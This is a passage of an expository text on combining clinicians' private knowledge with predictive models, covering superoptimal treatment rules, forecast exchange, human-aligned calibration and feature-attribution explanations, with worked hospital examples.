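If the hospital treats everyone, 65% recover, and if it treats no one, 65% recover. Any other rule that ignores the feature gives 65% too. A physician who makes the right choice for 75% of the patients of each kind gets 75% to recover. A colleague who is right only 25% of the time gets 55%. Sorting the patients by what each physician intends to do gives these rates:

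| | Recover with treatment | Recover without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First physician intends to treat | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| First physician intends not to treat | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Second physician intends to treat | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Second physician intends not to treat | 77.5% | 57.5% |

A system that knows these rates follows the first physician and does the opposite of what the second intends. In both cases 75% of the patients recover, so the second physician's intentions contain as much information as the first's. Only a physician who is right exactly half the time contributes nothing. If someone could see the feature and always chose correctly, 85% would recover, so even a useful intention carries only part of the information in U.

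With the first physician, the system only copies her decisions. The benefit is larger when a physician judges some patients well and others badly. Suppose she is right about 75% of younger patients and 25% of older ones, and the two groups are the same size. If she decides alone, 65% of her patients recover, no more than under a rule that ignores the private feature. If a system follows her decisions for younger patients and reverses them for older ones, 75% recover. To do this, the system needs both the patient's age from the chart and the physician's intention.

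Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, call rules of this kind superoptimal, because they do at least as well as the best rule based on recorded features alone. The best rule based on both X and the physician's intention can't do worse than the best rule based on X alone, or worse than the physician, because the possible rules include ignoring the intention and always following it. If no private feature influences both the choice and the outcome, the superoptimal rule is the same as the best rule based on X alone.

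*Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2026) extends the result to more than two actions and to sequences of decisions, and works out when the gain is positive. The system beats the best rule based on X if, for some records, the better action depends on the human's intention. It beats the human if some group of patients would do better with the opposite of her intended action. In the paper's toy example, a human who always matches her action to the hidden feature earns 0.6 on average, the best rule without that feature earns 0.4, and the system that uses her intention earns 1.0. The system also earns 1.0 with a human who always does the reverse, although she would lose 0.6 on her own.

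All this assumes that the system knows the recovery rates, but ordinary records contain only half of them. When physicians decide freely, treatment always matches their intention, so the first physician's records would show the 77.5% and 72.5% rates but not the 57.5% or 52.5%. The direct way to find the missing rates is to ask physicians what they intend and then randomise the treatment anyway.

With only two options, a hospital can also combine its records with an ordinary randomised trial on the same kind of patients. The trial shows that 65% would recover if everyone got the treatment. The first physician would treat half of these patients, and 77.5% of that half recover with treatment. For the overall rate to be 65%, the rate in the other half must be 52.5%. The same subtraction gives the 57.5%. This is why, as *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* reports, estimating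 a superoptimal rule for a two-option treatment from non-experimental data requires no more assumptions than estimating an ordinary one. With three options, the average depends on two unknown rates, so the subtraction no longer works.

### When intentions no longer count

One objection to a system that reverses a physician's decisions is that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical, as *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out. That paper recasts the casino's drunk and sober gamblers as rich and poor patients. It proposes learning from whether people comply with the treatment they get, which also gives a partial view of the hidden differences between them. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as a trade-off between the best outcome and the decision-maker's autonomy. If a hospital found that a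 physician was wrong about three quarters of her patients, it would probably retrain her before building software to reverse her decisions.

Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, raise a more practical objection. People who can't carry out their choice have little reason to state it, or even to think about it. If they have seen the system contradict them repeatedly, their answers may become unreliable. In the example, if the first physician stops looking at patients and answers "treat" every time, recovery falls from 75% to 65%. If the second physician learns that the system reverses her answers and starts reporting the opposite of what she thinks, her answers improve, but the system still reverses them. The resulting decisions are worse, and recovery falls to 55%.

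An initiation regime is a solution for treatments with several stages. Until the system takes over, the physician treats the patient as she sees fit, and the system only records what happens. At each stage, the system compares letting her continue with taking over. If it takes over, it uses the patient's record, the physician's earlier choices and the choice she was about to make, and an algorithm makes all later decisions without asking her. The handover can come at a different stage for each patient. Since the options include taking over at the start and never taking over, the best initiation regime does at least as well as the physician alone or the algorithm alone.

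Until the handover, the physician's intentions are real decisions, so she has good reason to think about them. But she treats many patients, and after enough handovers she may learn when her choices stop taking effect. The mathematics assumes that she doesn't react to this.

Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate the method with a trial of 630 people with chronic lower back pain. It randomly assigned them to the drug duloxetine or to enhanced self-care, and three months later to exercise and manual therapy or to acceptance and commitment therapy, a psychological treatment. The trial didn't record what physicians would have recommended, so the researchers imagine another 1,000 patients whose physicians chose freely. The example shows how to combine the two kinds of data, but it isn't evidence that the method would reduce patients' pain. They say nobody has yet run a multi-stage trial that records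 intentions in this way.

### Exchanging forecasts until they agree

A physician's forecast can give the system more information than her intended decision. If she admits every patient whose risk she puts above 5%, for example, her decision to admit doesn't show whether she thinks the risk is 6% or 60%. If the model also makes a forecast, the physician and the model can each respond to the other's.

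In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two perfect reasoners with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. If each knows the other's forecast, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end, the forecasts must be equal. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work in which the two reasoners take turns stating and updating their forecasts. They come close to agreement after a number of rounds that doesn't depend on how complicated their evidence is.

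Here is an invented example, in which the four kinds of patients are equally common:

| Risk of an adverse event | Not pale | Pale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal haemoglobin | 10% | 50% |
| Low haemoglobin | 30% | 70% |

The model has the haemoglobin value, and the physician has seen the patient but not the chart. For a pale patient with low haemoglobin, the model's forecast is 50% and the physician's is 60%. When she sees the 50%, she can tell that the haemoglobin is low, because otherwise the model's forecast would have been 30%. She raises her forecast to 70%, and the model's forecast then rises to 70% too. Averaging the first two forecasts would have given 55%, which is further from 70% than the physician's first forecast.

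She can draw this conclusion only because she knows the table. Real physicians and models share no such table, so Collina and colleagues have them learn from past cases instead. For each case, the model gives a forecast based on X, the physician answers with one based on U and the model's forecast, and they continue for a fixed number of rounds, K. Both then learn the outcome before the next case. Neither sees the other's features. In an extension, they exchange only the actions they would take, such as "admit".

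The benchmark is the best rule h, in some chosen class, that uses both sets of features. With pₜ as the final forecast for case t, the guarantee over T cases is

Σ (pₜ − Yₜ)² ≤ min Σ (h(Xₜ, Uₜ) − Yₜ)² + o(T)

where the minimum is over all rules h in the class, and o(T) is a quantity that grows more slowly than the number of cases. The average extra error per case therefore tends to zero. The class can be, for example, all linear rules with weights up to a certain size. The number of rounds has to grow with the number of cases, though more slowly.

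The guarantee has two conditions. First, within every group of cases that share a party's current forecast and the other party's previous one, no rule based on that party's own features should have predicted better than the party did. Software can meet this condition by keeping a separate learner for each situation, such as round 3 when the physician has just answered 60% to 70%. With 20 rounds and ten bands of forecasts, the model needs 91 learners, each with enough cases to learn from.

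The second condition is that whenever a joint rule predicts better than a constant forecast, some rule that uses only one party's features also does, if only slightly. Linear rules meet this condition, but the guaranteed improvement is small. If no rule's forecast exceeds 1 in absolute value (before adding a constant) and the joint rule reduces squared error by 0.1, the theorem guarantees that one party alone can reduce it by 0.1²/16, or about 0.0006.

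These guarantees can require more rounds than is practical for people. Collina and colleagues prove that in at least one of K rounds, the share of forecasts that differ from the previous ones by ε or more is at most 1/(2Kε²), plus a term for imperfect learning. Even with perfect learning, guaranteeing forecasts within ten percentage points of each other in 90% of cases takes 500 rounds. That is a worst case, and one exchange was enough in the example above. The accuracy guarantee improves even more slowly. For linear rules, halving the part of the bound that depends on the number of rounds takes 64 times as many rounds.

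Some back-and-forth is necessary, though. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which the best forecast from X, the best from U and the best from both are all linear, yet no formula applied to the first two forecasts is as accurate as the third. Their protocol also avoids the limit Peng and colleagues proved, which applies to fixed rules for combining two forecasts without further exchange.

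The theorem requires the human to meet the learning condition too. Collina and colleagues show how algorithms can meet it, but they don't show that physicians do. A physician would have to notice, for instance, that her estimate tends to be five points too high when she predicts 60% and the model has just lowered its prediction to 40%. She would also have to learn the outcome of every case, which selective labels often prevent.

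Even perfect reasoners can agree on a forecast before they have shared all their relevant information. Suppose a patient needs exactly one dose of a drug today, and either no dose or two doses will harm her. The model has her chart, which shows whether the ward has given her a dose. The nurse knows from talking to her whether she took one at home. Each event has a 50% chance, independent of the other. The model's forecast of harm is therefore 50% whatever is in the chart, and the nurse's is 50% whatever the patient told her. The forecasts agree immediately, so exchanging them adds no information, although the chart and the patient's answer together show for certain whether she will be harmed.

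Collina and colleagues give an abstract version in which Y is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1 (exclusive-or). This violates the second condition because the two features together determine Y, but neither party alone can predict it better than a constant would. If both parties reason perfectly, the failure requires an exactly even split. If 60% of patients took a dose at home, the model would forecast 60% for patients who had a dose on the ward and 40% for the rest, so the nurse could work out from the forecast what was in the chart. If the split were 51 to 49, both forecasts would round to 50% at the nearest ten points, and the nurse could no longer tell them apart.

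The other methods can work here. A form could include a question about whether the patient took her dose at home, although the model must be able to represent the interaction, which the logistic regressions in Lage and colleagues' experiments can't do without an added term. The nurse could also enter her intended decision. If she plans to give a dose only to patients who haven't had one at home, the system can infer from her plan whether the patient has had one, which it couldn't infer from her forecast.

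### Models that question, read and listen

Forms, intentions and forecasts all require people to put what they know into a format the model can use. A language model accepts ordinary sentences, including facts that nobody planned for. A physician can type that the patient broke his leg this morning, and the model can apply general knowledge about broken legs. However, the relevant facts may not reach the model.

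*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant played the patient, chose one of five actions ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

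| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

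The first two rows of the table compare models given the written scenario directly with the same models used by a person. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant began with only part of the relevant information, and in seven of these the participant added symptoms later. More information was lost after the models replied, because participants often left a relevant condition that the model had mentioned out of their answers. Participants had little help in choosing among the suggested conditions, because only 34% of them were correct.

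Some errors came from the models. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

The participants had the facts in a written script but were not in pain themselves, so real patients may do better or worse. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a developer can't establish whether they do by testing them on exams or simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the models scored better, and the results correlated only weakly with those from human participants. Performance on medical exam questions was also largely unrelated to performance with human participants.

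Questions to the patient are one way of widening X. Hospitals can also connect notes, cameras and recordings, and each of these brings in some private features and leaves others out:

| New input | What it can bring in | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes | Observations that someone thought worth recording, such as "pale" | Whatever nobody wrote down before the model ran |
| Photographs or video | Pallor, posture, laboured breathing | Smell, touch, anything out of shot |
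| Recorded consultations | The patient's own account, tone of voice, hesitation | What she shows without saying, or says when the recording is off |
| Questions to the patient | Facts she didn't think to mention | Facts she doesn't know or won't disclose |

Collina and colleagues mention that a patient's demeanour, mood and smell are hard to encode for a model. A recording may capture some of the demeanour and mood, but nothing in the table captures smell. A physician may also know how this patient usually looks, which a single photograph doesn't show.

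A model that gets a fact from a note or a photograph must still give it the right weight. The 50% risk for pale patients came from outcomes at the hospital, and a language model that reads the word "pale" may never have been trained on those outcomes. The hospital can check the model's estimates for patients whose notes contain the word against what happened to them. Notes also mix observations with conclusions, so a phrase such as "looks septic" can reintroduce leakage.

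The model can also misread a photograph or a note, so somebody has to decide which readings to check. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) treat the AI's assessment of each factor in a case as a noisy signal, and a human's correction as information the system can request when it is worth the effort. In the deferral example, pallor didn't change the decision for patients scored 50%, so checking a photograph for it would waste time, but for those scored 20%, a wrong reading could send home a patient who should stay.

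After a hospital adds to the model's inputs, X, it has to run the pairing test again, because evidence that physicians knew something extra under the old inputs no longer applies.

Some facts stay out of the model's data even when they would be easy to record. Lage and colleagues note that European data-protection law requires organisations to collect only the data they need. A patient may also tell her physician about drug use or violence at home on the understanding that it won't go into the record. Even asking for such a fact can disclose something. If the man in the emergency room is asked on a screen whether he takes testosterone, anyone who can see the screen can infer that he is suspected of taking it.

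Collina and colleagues give legal limits on sharing data as one reason for exchanging forecasts instead. But a forecast can reveal the fact behind it, as when the physician inferred a low haemoglobin from the model's 50%. A physician's intended decision can also reveal a fact if she would make that decision for only one kind of patient. If she has promised to keep something out of the system entirely, she has to weigh it against the score herself.

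## Showing how confident the model is

A physician who herself combines the model's score with information the model lacks has to know what the score implies for her patient. Many systems display the model's confidence to help with this. For a yes-or-no outcome, the confidence is usually the score in another form, so a system may show a 30% probability of an event as "no event, 70% confident". Builders generally aim for a calibrated number, but calibration holds only on average across patients with the same score, and the physician has additional information from seeing her patient.

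### A higher score and a lower risk

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show how a calibrated score can mislead a sensible user. They assume that a physician who would treat one patient would also treat another if she and the model were both at least as confident about the second patient. They call a policy with this property monotone.

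In an invented example, a burdensome treatment is worthwhile only if the patient's chance of having a bleeding ulcer is above 65%. The model gives 200 patients a 40% chance and another 200 a 60% chance. A physician looks at all 400 and, in each group, feels confident that 100 patients have an ulcer and doubtful about the other 100.

| Model's score | Ulcers when the physician is confident | Ulcers when she is doubtful | All |
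|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 |

The model is calibrated, and the physician's confidence is also informative. Of the patients she is confident about, 65% have an ulcer, compared with 35% of the others. But among the patients she is confident about, an ulcer is less likely when the model's score is 60% than when it is 40%.

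This could happen if her confidence comes from how pale the patients look. Suppose the patients scored 40% had their blood tests several days ago, so pallor reveals bleeding since then. The patients scored 60% had tests this morning, and the results already show any blood loss that pallor could reveal.

The best policy is to treat only the 100 patients who have a score of 40% and whom the physician is confident about. This looks perverse because she must withhold treatment from patients she is equally confident about when the model gives them a higher score. A threshold of 65% means that if a missed ulcer has a loss of 0.35, a needless treatment has a loss of 0.65. Of those 100 patients, 70 have ulcers, so treating them all gains 70 × 0.35 − 30 × 0.65 = 5. A monotone policy that treats them must also treat the 100 patients she is confident about who have a score of 60%, which loses 5. No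 monotone policy here does better than treating nobody.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such cases exist even if the score is exactly the probability of the outcome given X, so a better model with the same inputs wouldn't rule them out. They suggest this helps explain why people in earlier experiments sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated scores.

The reversal does harm in the example only because the treatment threshold lies between 60% and 70%. If treatment were worthwhile above 50%, the best policy would be to treat everyone except the patients scored 40% whom the physician doubts, and that policy is monotone. The paper also calls monotone decision-makers rational, but only in a narrow sense. A physician who had this table would be right to violate monotonicity, but most users know at best that the score is calibrated.

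### Human-aligned calibration

To rule out such reversals, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez add a condition called alignment. Let b be the model's score and h the human's own confidence before seeing it. The score is aligned, up to a tolerance α, if

P(Y = 1 | b, h) − P(Y = 1 | b′, h′) ≤ α whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′

If the human and the model are both at least as confident in one group of cases as in another, alignment allows the outcome to be at most α less likely in the first group. The full definition also lets the builder set aside a small share of cases at each level of human confidence. In the example, the largest drop is from 70% to 60%, so α is 0.1. A score that is both aligned and calibrated has human-aligned calibration.

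If the score is aligned, some monotone policy comes close to the best policy based on b and h. With m as the loss from a missed case and n as the loss from a needless action, its average loss is higher by at most

α (m + 1.5n)

With perfect alignment, α is zero and a monotone policy can be the best one. The bound is loose in the example, where it is 0.1 × (0.35 + 0.975), or about 0.13 per patient, while the actual shortfall is 5 over 400 patients, or 0.0125 per patient. The theorem shows only that a good monotone policy exists, so a physician still has to find it.

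A builder can achieve alignment by calibrating the score separately within each level of the human's confidence. The physician states her confidence, and the system then displays the outcome rate among past patients who had a similar score and about whom physicians were equally confident. In the example, the display would show 70% or 10% for the patients originally scored 40%, depending on her answer, and 60% for all the others. She could then treat every patient whose displayed figure is above 65%.

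The displayed figure now includes her own confidence, so if she took it as a second opinion she would count her view twice, as with the blood-culture orders. A system that works this way has to make clear that it has already used her answer.

She also has to answer before seeing the score, because a display can change how confident people feel. The effect was slight in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. When the system displayed its certainty, clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnoses was 7.82 for images it was sure about and 7.69 for the others. Without that display the averages were 7.54 and 7.47, and the difference was not significant.

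### How much data alignment takes

The simplest method sorts past cases by the human's level of confidence, divides each level into bins with equal numbers of cases, and replaces the scores in each bin with the observed outcome rate. If there are K levels and the rarest contains a share γ of all cases, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to

K / (α² λ γ)

multiplied by a logarithmic term, where λ is one divided by the number of bins per level. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many cases.

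If each rate takes about 100 cases, as the rate for pale patients did, a hospital using five bins needs 500 cases at each level of physician confidence. If physicians choose the rarest level for only 5% of patients, the hospital needs about 10,000 patients, and it has to record the physician's confidence before the score appears and the outcome afterwards. Selective labels can distort these rates too. If the hospital pools data from all its physicians, one who says "confident" more readily than her colleagues will also see rates that are too high for her patients.

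### Four tasks and a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first tested the theory on 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans from an existing dataset. Participants judged which period a painting came from, whether a comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, or whether someone in census data earned more than $50,000. They stated their confidence, saw the model's, and could then revise their own. Whatever their initial confidence, they moved further towards a yes when the model's confidence was higher, as the monotone assumption predicts.

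The city task had almost no violations of alignment, and it was the only one where people helped by the model had a higher AUC than the model alone. The census task had the worst violation, a drop of 0.30. In that task, the model's help raised people's AUC from 0.773 to 0.799, but the model alone reached 0.800. The researchers advise caution about this comparison because the four tasks differ in much more than alignment.

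Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then varied alignment in an experiment, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. In it, 401 participants played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, the game picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card, and then saw a model's probability that it was red. They could change their guess and earned money for correct ones. The model's probability was calibrated, but the real share of red cards in a pile was always somewhat above or below it. The 21 cards were therefore private features, information that the model lacked.

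The researchers controlled alignment by choosing those cards. One group got a fair sample. For another, they skewed the sample towards the model's figure, so that participants saw too few red cards when the pile had more than the figure suggested. This raised the largest alignment error from 0.06 to 0.20. For a third group, they skewed the sample away from the model's figure, and the largest error was 0.10.

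Participants whose first guess was the less likely colour switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group. Those who had already guessed the more likely colour kept it one or two points less often in the better-aligned groups.

The 15-point difference is probably not the effect the theorem describes, because the best monotone policy would have done almost equally well in every group. Skewing the cards towards the model's figure also made participants agree with the model more often, including when both were wrong, so the model had fewer mistakes to correct.

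A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison because its participants saw cards skewed in the same way as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the model's figure within four levels of human confidence. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Final guesses improved by about 2 points whether the first guess was right or wrong, but the evidence was strong only for participants whose first guess was right.

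Even this modest gain required a lot of data. The researchers recruited 302 more people to play the game and kept about 6,000 of their rounds for the recalibration. They also used the real share of red cards in each pile, which gives steadier estimates than single outcomes. Hospitals have no equivalent of that share, because they can observe only whether each patient had the event.

A physician might also learn an odd-looking policy from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that alignment makes this easier. If she has four levels of confidence and the model's score can take ten values, she has 40 combinations to learn about. Under perfect alignment, she only needs to learn one cut-off score for each of her four confidence levels.

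The researchers ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs had lower losses while learning than one that treated every combination separately, except in the census task, where the outcome did not rise steadily with the score. This result doesn't show how quickly people would learn. The algorithms also received the outcome of every case regardless of the decision, while a physician often doesn't find out.

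### When people know which feature the model lacks

Participants in the card game did not know that they had better information than the model. The instructions told them that it saw every card but could make errors, although the researchers argue that its figure was only as informative as a sample of 13 cards. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) told some participants exactly what information the model lacked.

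The researchers asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, using eight attributes such as age and occupation. Half of the participants worked with a model that had all eight. The others worked with a model that lacked marital status, the most important attribute. The researchers told this second group what the model lacked and labelled marital status "extra information for you" in each profile. Independently of this, half of the participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as the number of times out of ten that it would be right. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to delegate to the model without seeing its prediction.

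After 20 practice cases, each participant made a prediction for 40 people and then chose between that prediction and the model's. Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its prediction more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Participants who knew that the model lacked data on marital status relied on the model as much as the others (p = 0.79).

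Neither the confidence display nor the extra attribute significantly changed the overall accuracy of the predictions participants made with the model's help. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Zhang and colleagues explain that the cases the model was unsure about were hard for people too. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, so when a low figure made them trust it less, their own judgment was not a better alternative.

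The experiment is a weak test of private features. Adding marital status raised the model's accuracy only from 83% to 84%, so even perfect use of it would have helped little. With 36 participants in each group, the researchers could not have detected such a small gain. How often people relied on the model is also the wrong measure, because a participant who knows someone's marital status should override the model in particular cases but may still rely on it just as often overall.

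Newer experiments often remove private features altogether. For example, the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* did not have the patients' medical history or information about their other illnesses, which they would normally know.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in admissions at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10, based on a model's predicted probability that the university would admit the applicant. They also read essays and recommendation letters, which the model did not capture. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and for each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score to display. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance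 of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

These professionals responded far less to a displayed number than the online workers did. The essays may have given them better information, or they may have paid little attention to the score. The experiment can't show whether they were right, because admissions have no agreed correct answer and the models were predicting the university's own decisions.

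### What to display

A hospital might try to warn physicians by showing the uncertainty in the model's score, for example with an interval around it. Such an interval mainly reflects how much data the builder had. With 1,000 past patients like this one, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. With 100,000, the margin is about 0.25 points. In both cases, the risk may still be 50% for the pale patients and 10% for the rest.

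The score is no better as a guide to U. The outcomes of patients scored 20% have a variance of 0.16, whether private features account for 0.03 of it, as pallor does, or for none. A score close to 0% or 100% does limit how much variance private features can account for. If the score is 2%, a feature that half the patients have can't raise their risk above 4%, but a feature that one patient in 50 has could still raise it to 100%.

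If the outcome is a quantity, the system can show the range of actual outcomes in past cases with the same estimate. Suppose a model values a house at $300,000, and nine out of ten houses with that estimate sold for between $240,000 and $370,000. A buyer who has smelled damp in the cellar can place the house towards the lower end. The range reflects chance as well as features the model lacks, so it shows the most that her visit could improve on the model's estimate.

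For a yes-or-no outcome, listing past results adds nothing to the 20%. The physician needs rates for groups that she can recognise. If staff have recorded pallor for a sample of patients, the display could read, "Of past patients with this score, 20% had an adverse event. The rate was 50% among those who looked pale and 10% among the others." If nobody has recorded it, the hospital can show one rate for patients physicians felt confident about and another for those they felt doubtful about. This takes the same data as human-aligned calibration. Showing the rates side by side should make double counting less likely than showing a single recalibrated figure, because the physician can see what her own judgment contributed.

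The wording also has to make clear which facts the number is based on. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) criticises displays that give only "the model's confidence in its prediction", since users can't tell whether the figure depends on the features of the case, on the prediction or on both. Zhang and colleagues' display referred to "individuals similar to this one", but when the model was not given marital status, those individuals could be married or single. A hospital can avoid this ambiguity by adding a sentence such as "The score does not include the patient's appearance."

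## Explaining a prediction to someone with further information

A very simple explanation is a note that the score leaves out the patient's appearance. Many systems offer more elaborate ones, such as a bar for each input showing how far it raised or lowered the score, a heatmap laid over an X-ray, or a similar past case. A physician who already has the score may gain nothing from any of these. It depends on how much of the model's input, X, she sees for herself and whether she also has U, the information the model lacks.

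### What an ideal user gains

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They define it as anything computed from the model's inputs and its prediction, which covers bars, heatmaps and similar cases alike. Their ideal user knows how often each outcome follows each combination of facts, and always takes the best action. If R is the best expected result that someone can reach with the information in brackets, s the score and Z the explanation, they prove that

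R(X, s, Z) = R(X, s) = R(X)

An ideal user who has X could compute both the score and the explanation herself, so neither can improve her decisions. This is still true if she also has private features U, however valuable they are, because the explanation is computed from inputs she already has.

At the other extreme is a user who has only the score. If the score is the exact probability given X, all the patients scored 30% have a 30% risk given their records, whatever the reasons behind the number. An explanation can't sort them into higher and lower risks. (A score that is merely calibrated may mix patients at 20% with patients at 40%, and then an explanation could help to separate them.)

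The explanation becomes useful to someone who has private features but sees only part of X. Here is an invented example with 200 patients, all correctly scored 30%:

| Main reason for the score | Pale patients | Events among them | Other patients | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Fainting, with normal haemoglobin | 20 | 14 (70%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |

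As in the earlier ulcer example, pallor adds information only when the blood test doesn't already reflect the bleeding. A physician who has the score and sees the patients, but not their charts, can only estimate the risk as 38% for pale patients and 22% for the others. If an urgent procedure is worthwhile above a 50% risk, she orders it for nobody. An explanation that names the main reason for the score lets her identify the 20 pale patients whose risk is 70%, and reduces her mean squared error from 0.204 to 0.190. A colleague on the telephone, who can't see which patients are pale, gains nothing from the same explanation, because the rate is 30% in both rows.

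An explanation has value for an ideal user if and only if it might contain something that would change her best action, given the other information she has. An explanation she could already have worked out herself therefore has no value for her.

Explanations can help real physicians more than ideal ones, because real physicians may have the chart open without having read it, or may not know how much a value matters. Guo and colleagues point out that anyone who offers an explanation to people with full access to the features X is assuming that they don't extract everything from them. To measure how much improvement is possible, the researchers compare the best result possible with the features to the best result possible with the human's own unaided decisions. If people may have private features, using only the model's inputs would underestimate the best possible result, so Guo and colleagues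 add the human's decisions to those inputs.

They applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Heatmaps of the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But heatmaps of randomly chosen words raised it by 7, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so much of the gain may have come from something other than the explanation's content. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were favourable. The explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already captured, and none raised accuracy by more than about one point. People and models read the same text in both experiments, so the results concern how well people use X, not how well they combine it with U.

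### Which evidence the score already counts

The haemoglobin example shows that an explanation has a special use for someone with private features. She can use it to check which of her evidence the score already reflects, and she should adjust the score only for the rest.

The most common tool for this is SHAP, a method of feature attribution that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It divides the difference between a patient's score and the average score among the inputs. Take a sepsis model with two inputs, whether someone has ordered antibiotics and whether the heart rate is fast. For a patient with both, the model's average output depends on how much of the record we reveal:

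| What we reveal about the patient | Average score of such patients |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| Fast heart rate | 10% |
| Antibiotic order | 30% |
| Both | 40% |

The order raises the figure by 24 points if we reveal it first, and by 30 if we reveal it after the heart rate. SHAP averages over the possible sequences, so the order gets a bar of 27 points and the heart rate gets one of 7. Added to the starting 6%, these bars give the patient's 40%. The calculation is the same with more inputs, but there are many more sequences to average.

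If the physician reading the display ordered the antibiotics herself because the patient looked ill, she may take the 40% as independent support for her suspicion unless she sees the bars. They show that most of the rise above the average comes from her own order. The same leakage inflates the measured accuracy of sepsis scores.

The label on the bar is more useful to her than its length. She can't work out what the model would have predicted without her order by subtracting 27 from 40. That gives 13%, but the table gives 10% for a patient known only to have a fast heart rate, and even that figure averages over patients with and without antibiotics. To get a score based on the evidence apart from her suspicion, the hospital needs a model that never receives the order.

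### Misreading the bars

A bar shows how an input affected the model's prediction, which may differ from how it affects the patient. In the pneumonia project described earlier, the bar for asthma would have pointed towards lower risk. That would have described the model accurately, but it would have been dangerous to treat asthma patients as lower risk because of it. A long bar also doesn't mean that changing the input would change the outcome in the way the bar suggests. Cancelling the antibiotics would lower the sepsis score but harm the patient.

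An input can also get the credit for a private feature that it stands in for. Return to the 1,000 patients of whom 250 are pale, with a 50% risk for the pale ones and 10% for the others. Suppose the model now learns how they arrived, and pale patients are more likely to have come by ambulance:

| | Pale | Not pale | Adverse events | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 150 | 50 | 80 | 40% |
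| Other arrival | 100 | 700 | 120 | 15% |

For a patient who came by ambulance, the display shows a risk of 40%, with a bar of 20 points for the ambulance. All 20 points are due to pallor, because among equally pale patients the manner of arrival makes no difference to the risk. A physician who knows that pallor raises the risk from 20% to 50% might add those 30 points to the displayed 40% and get 70%, but the right figure is 50%. If the patient isn't pale, the right figure is 10%, and the ambulance should add nothing. The label "ambulance" doesn't show this, so she would need to know how ambulance arrival and pallor are related.

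A feature-attribution chart usually has no bar for a feature that the model doesn't receive, so a reader can easily mistake a list of fifteen inputs for a complete account of what matters. If the designer does include a row for the missing feature, its value is zero, just as it would be for a feature that the model received but that had no effect on the prediction. A physician needs to distinguish the two cases because she can normally ignore a feature that adds nothing to the rest of the record, but should use one that the model never received if she knows that it predicts the outcome.

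### Clinicians with a history, a model with an image

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested explanations on clinicians who had much more information than the model. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. The clinicians had the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, while the model used only the X-ray. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model.

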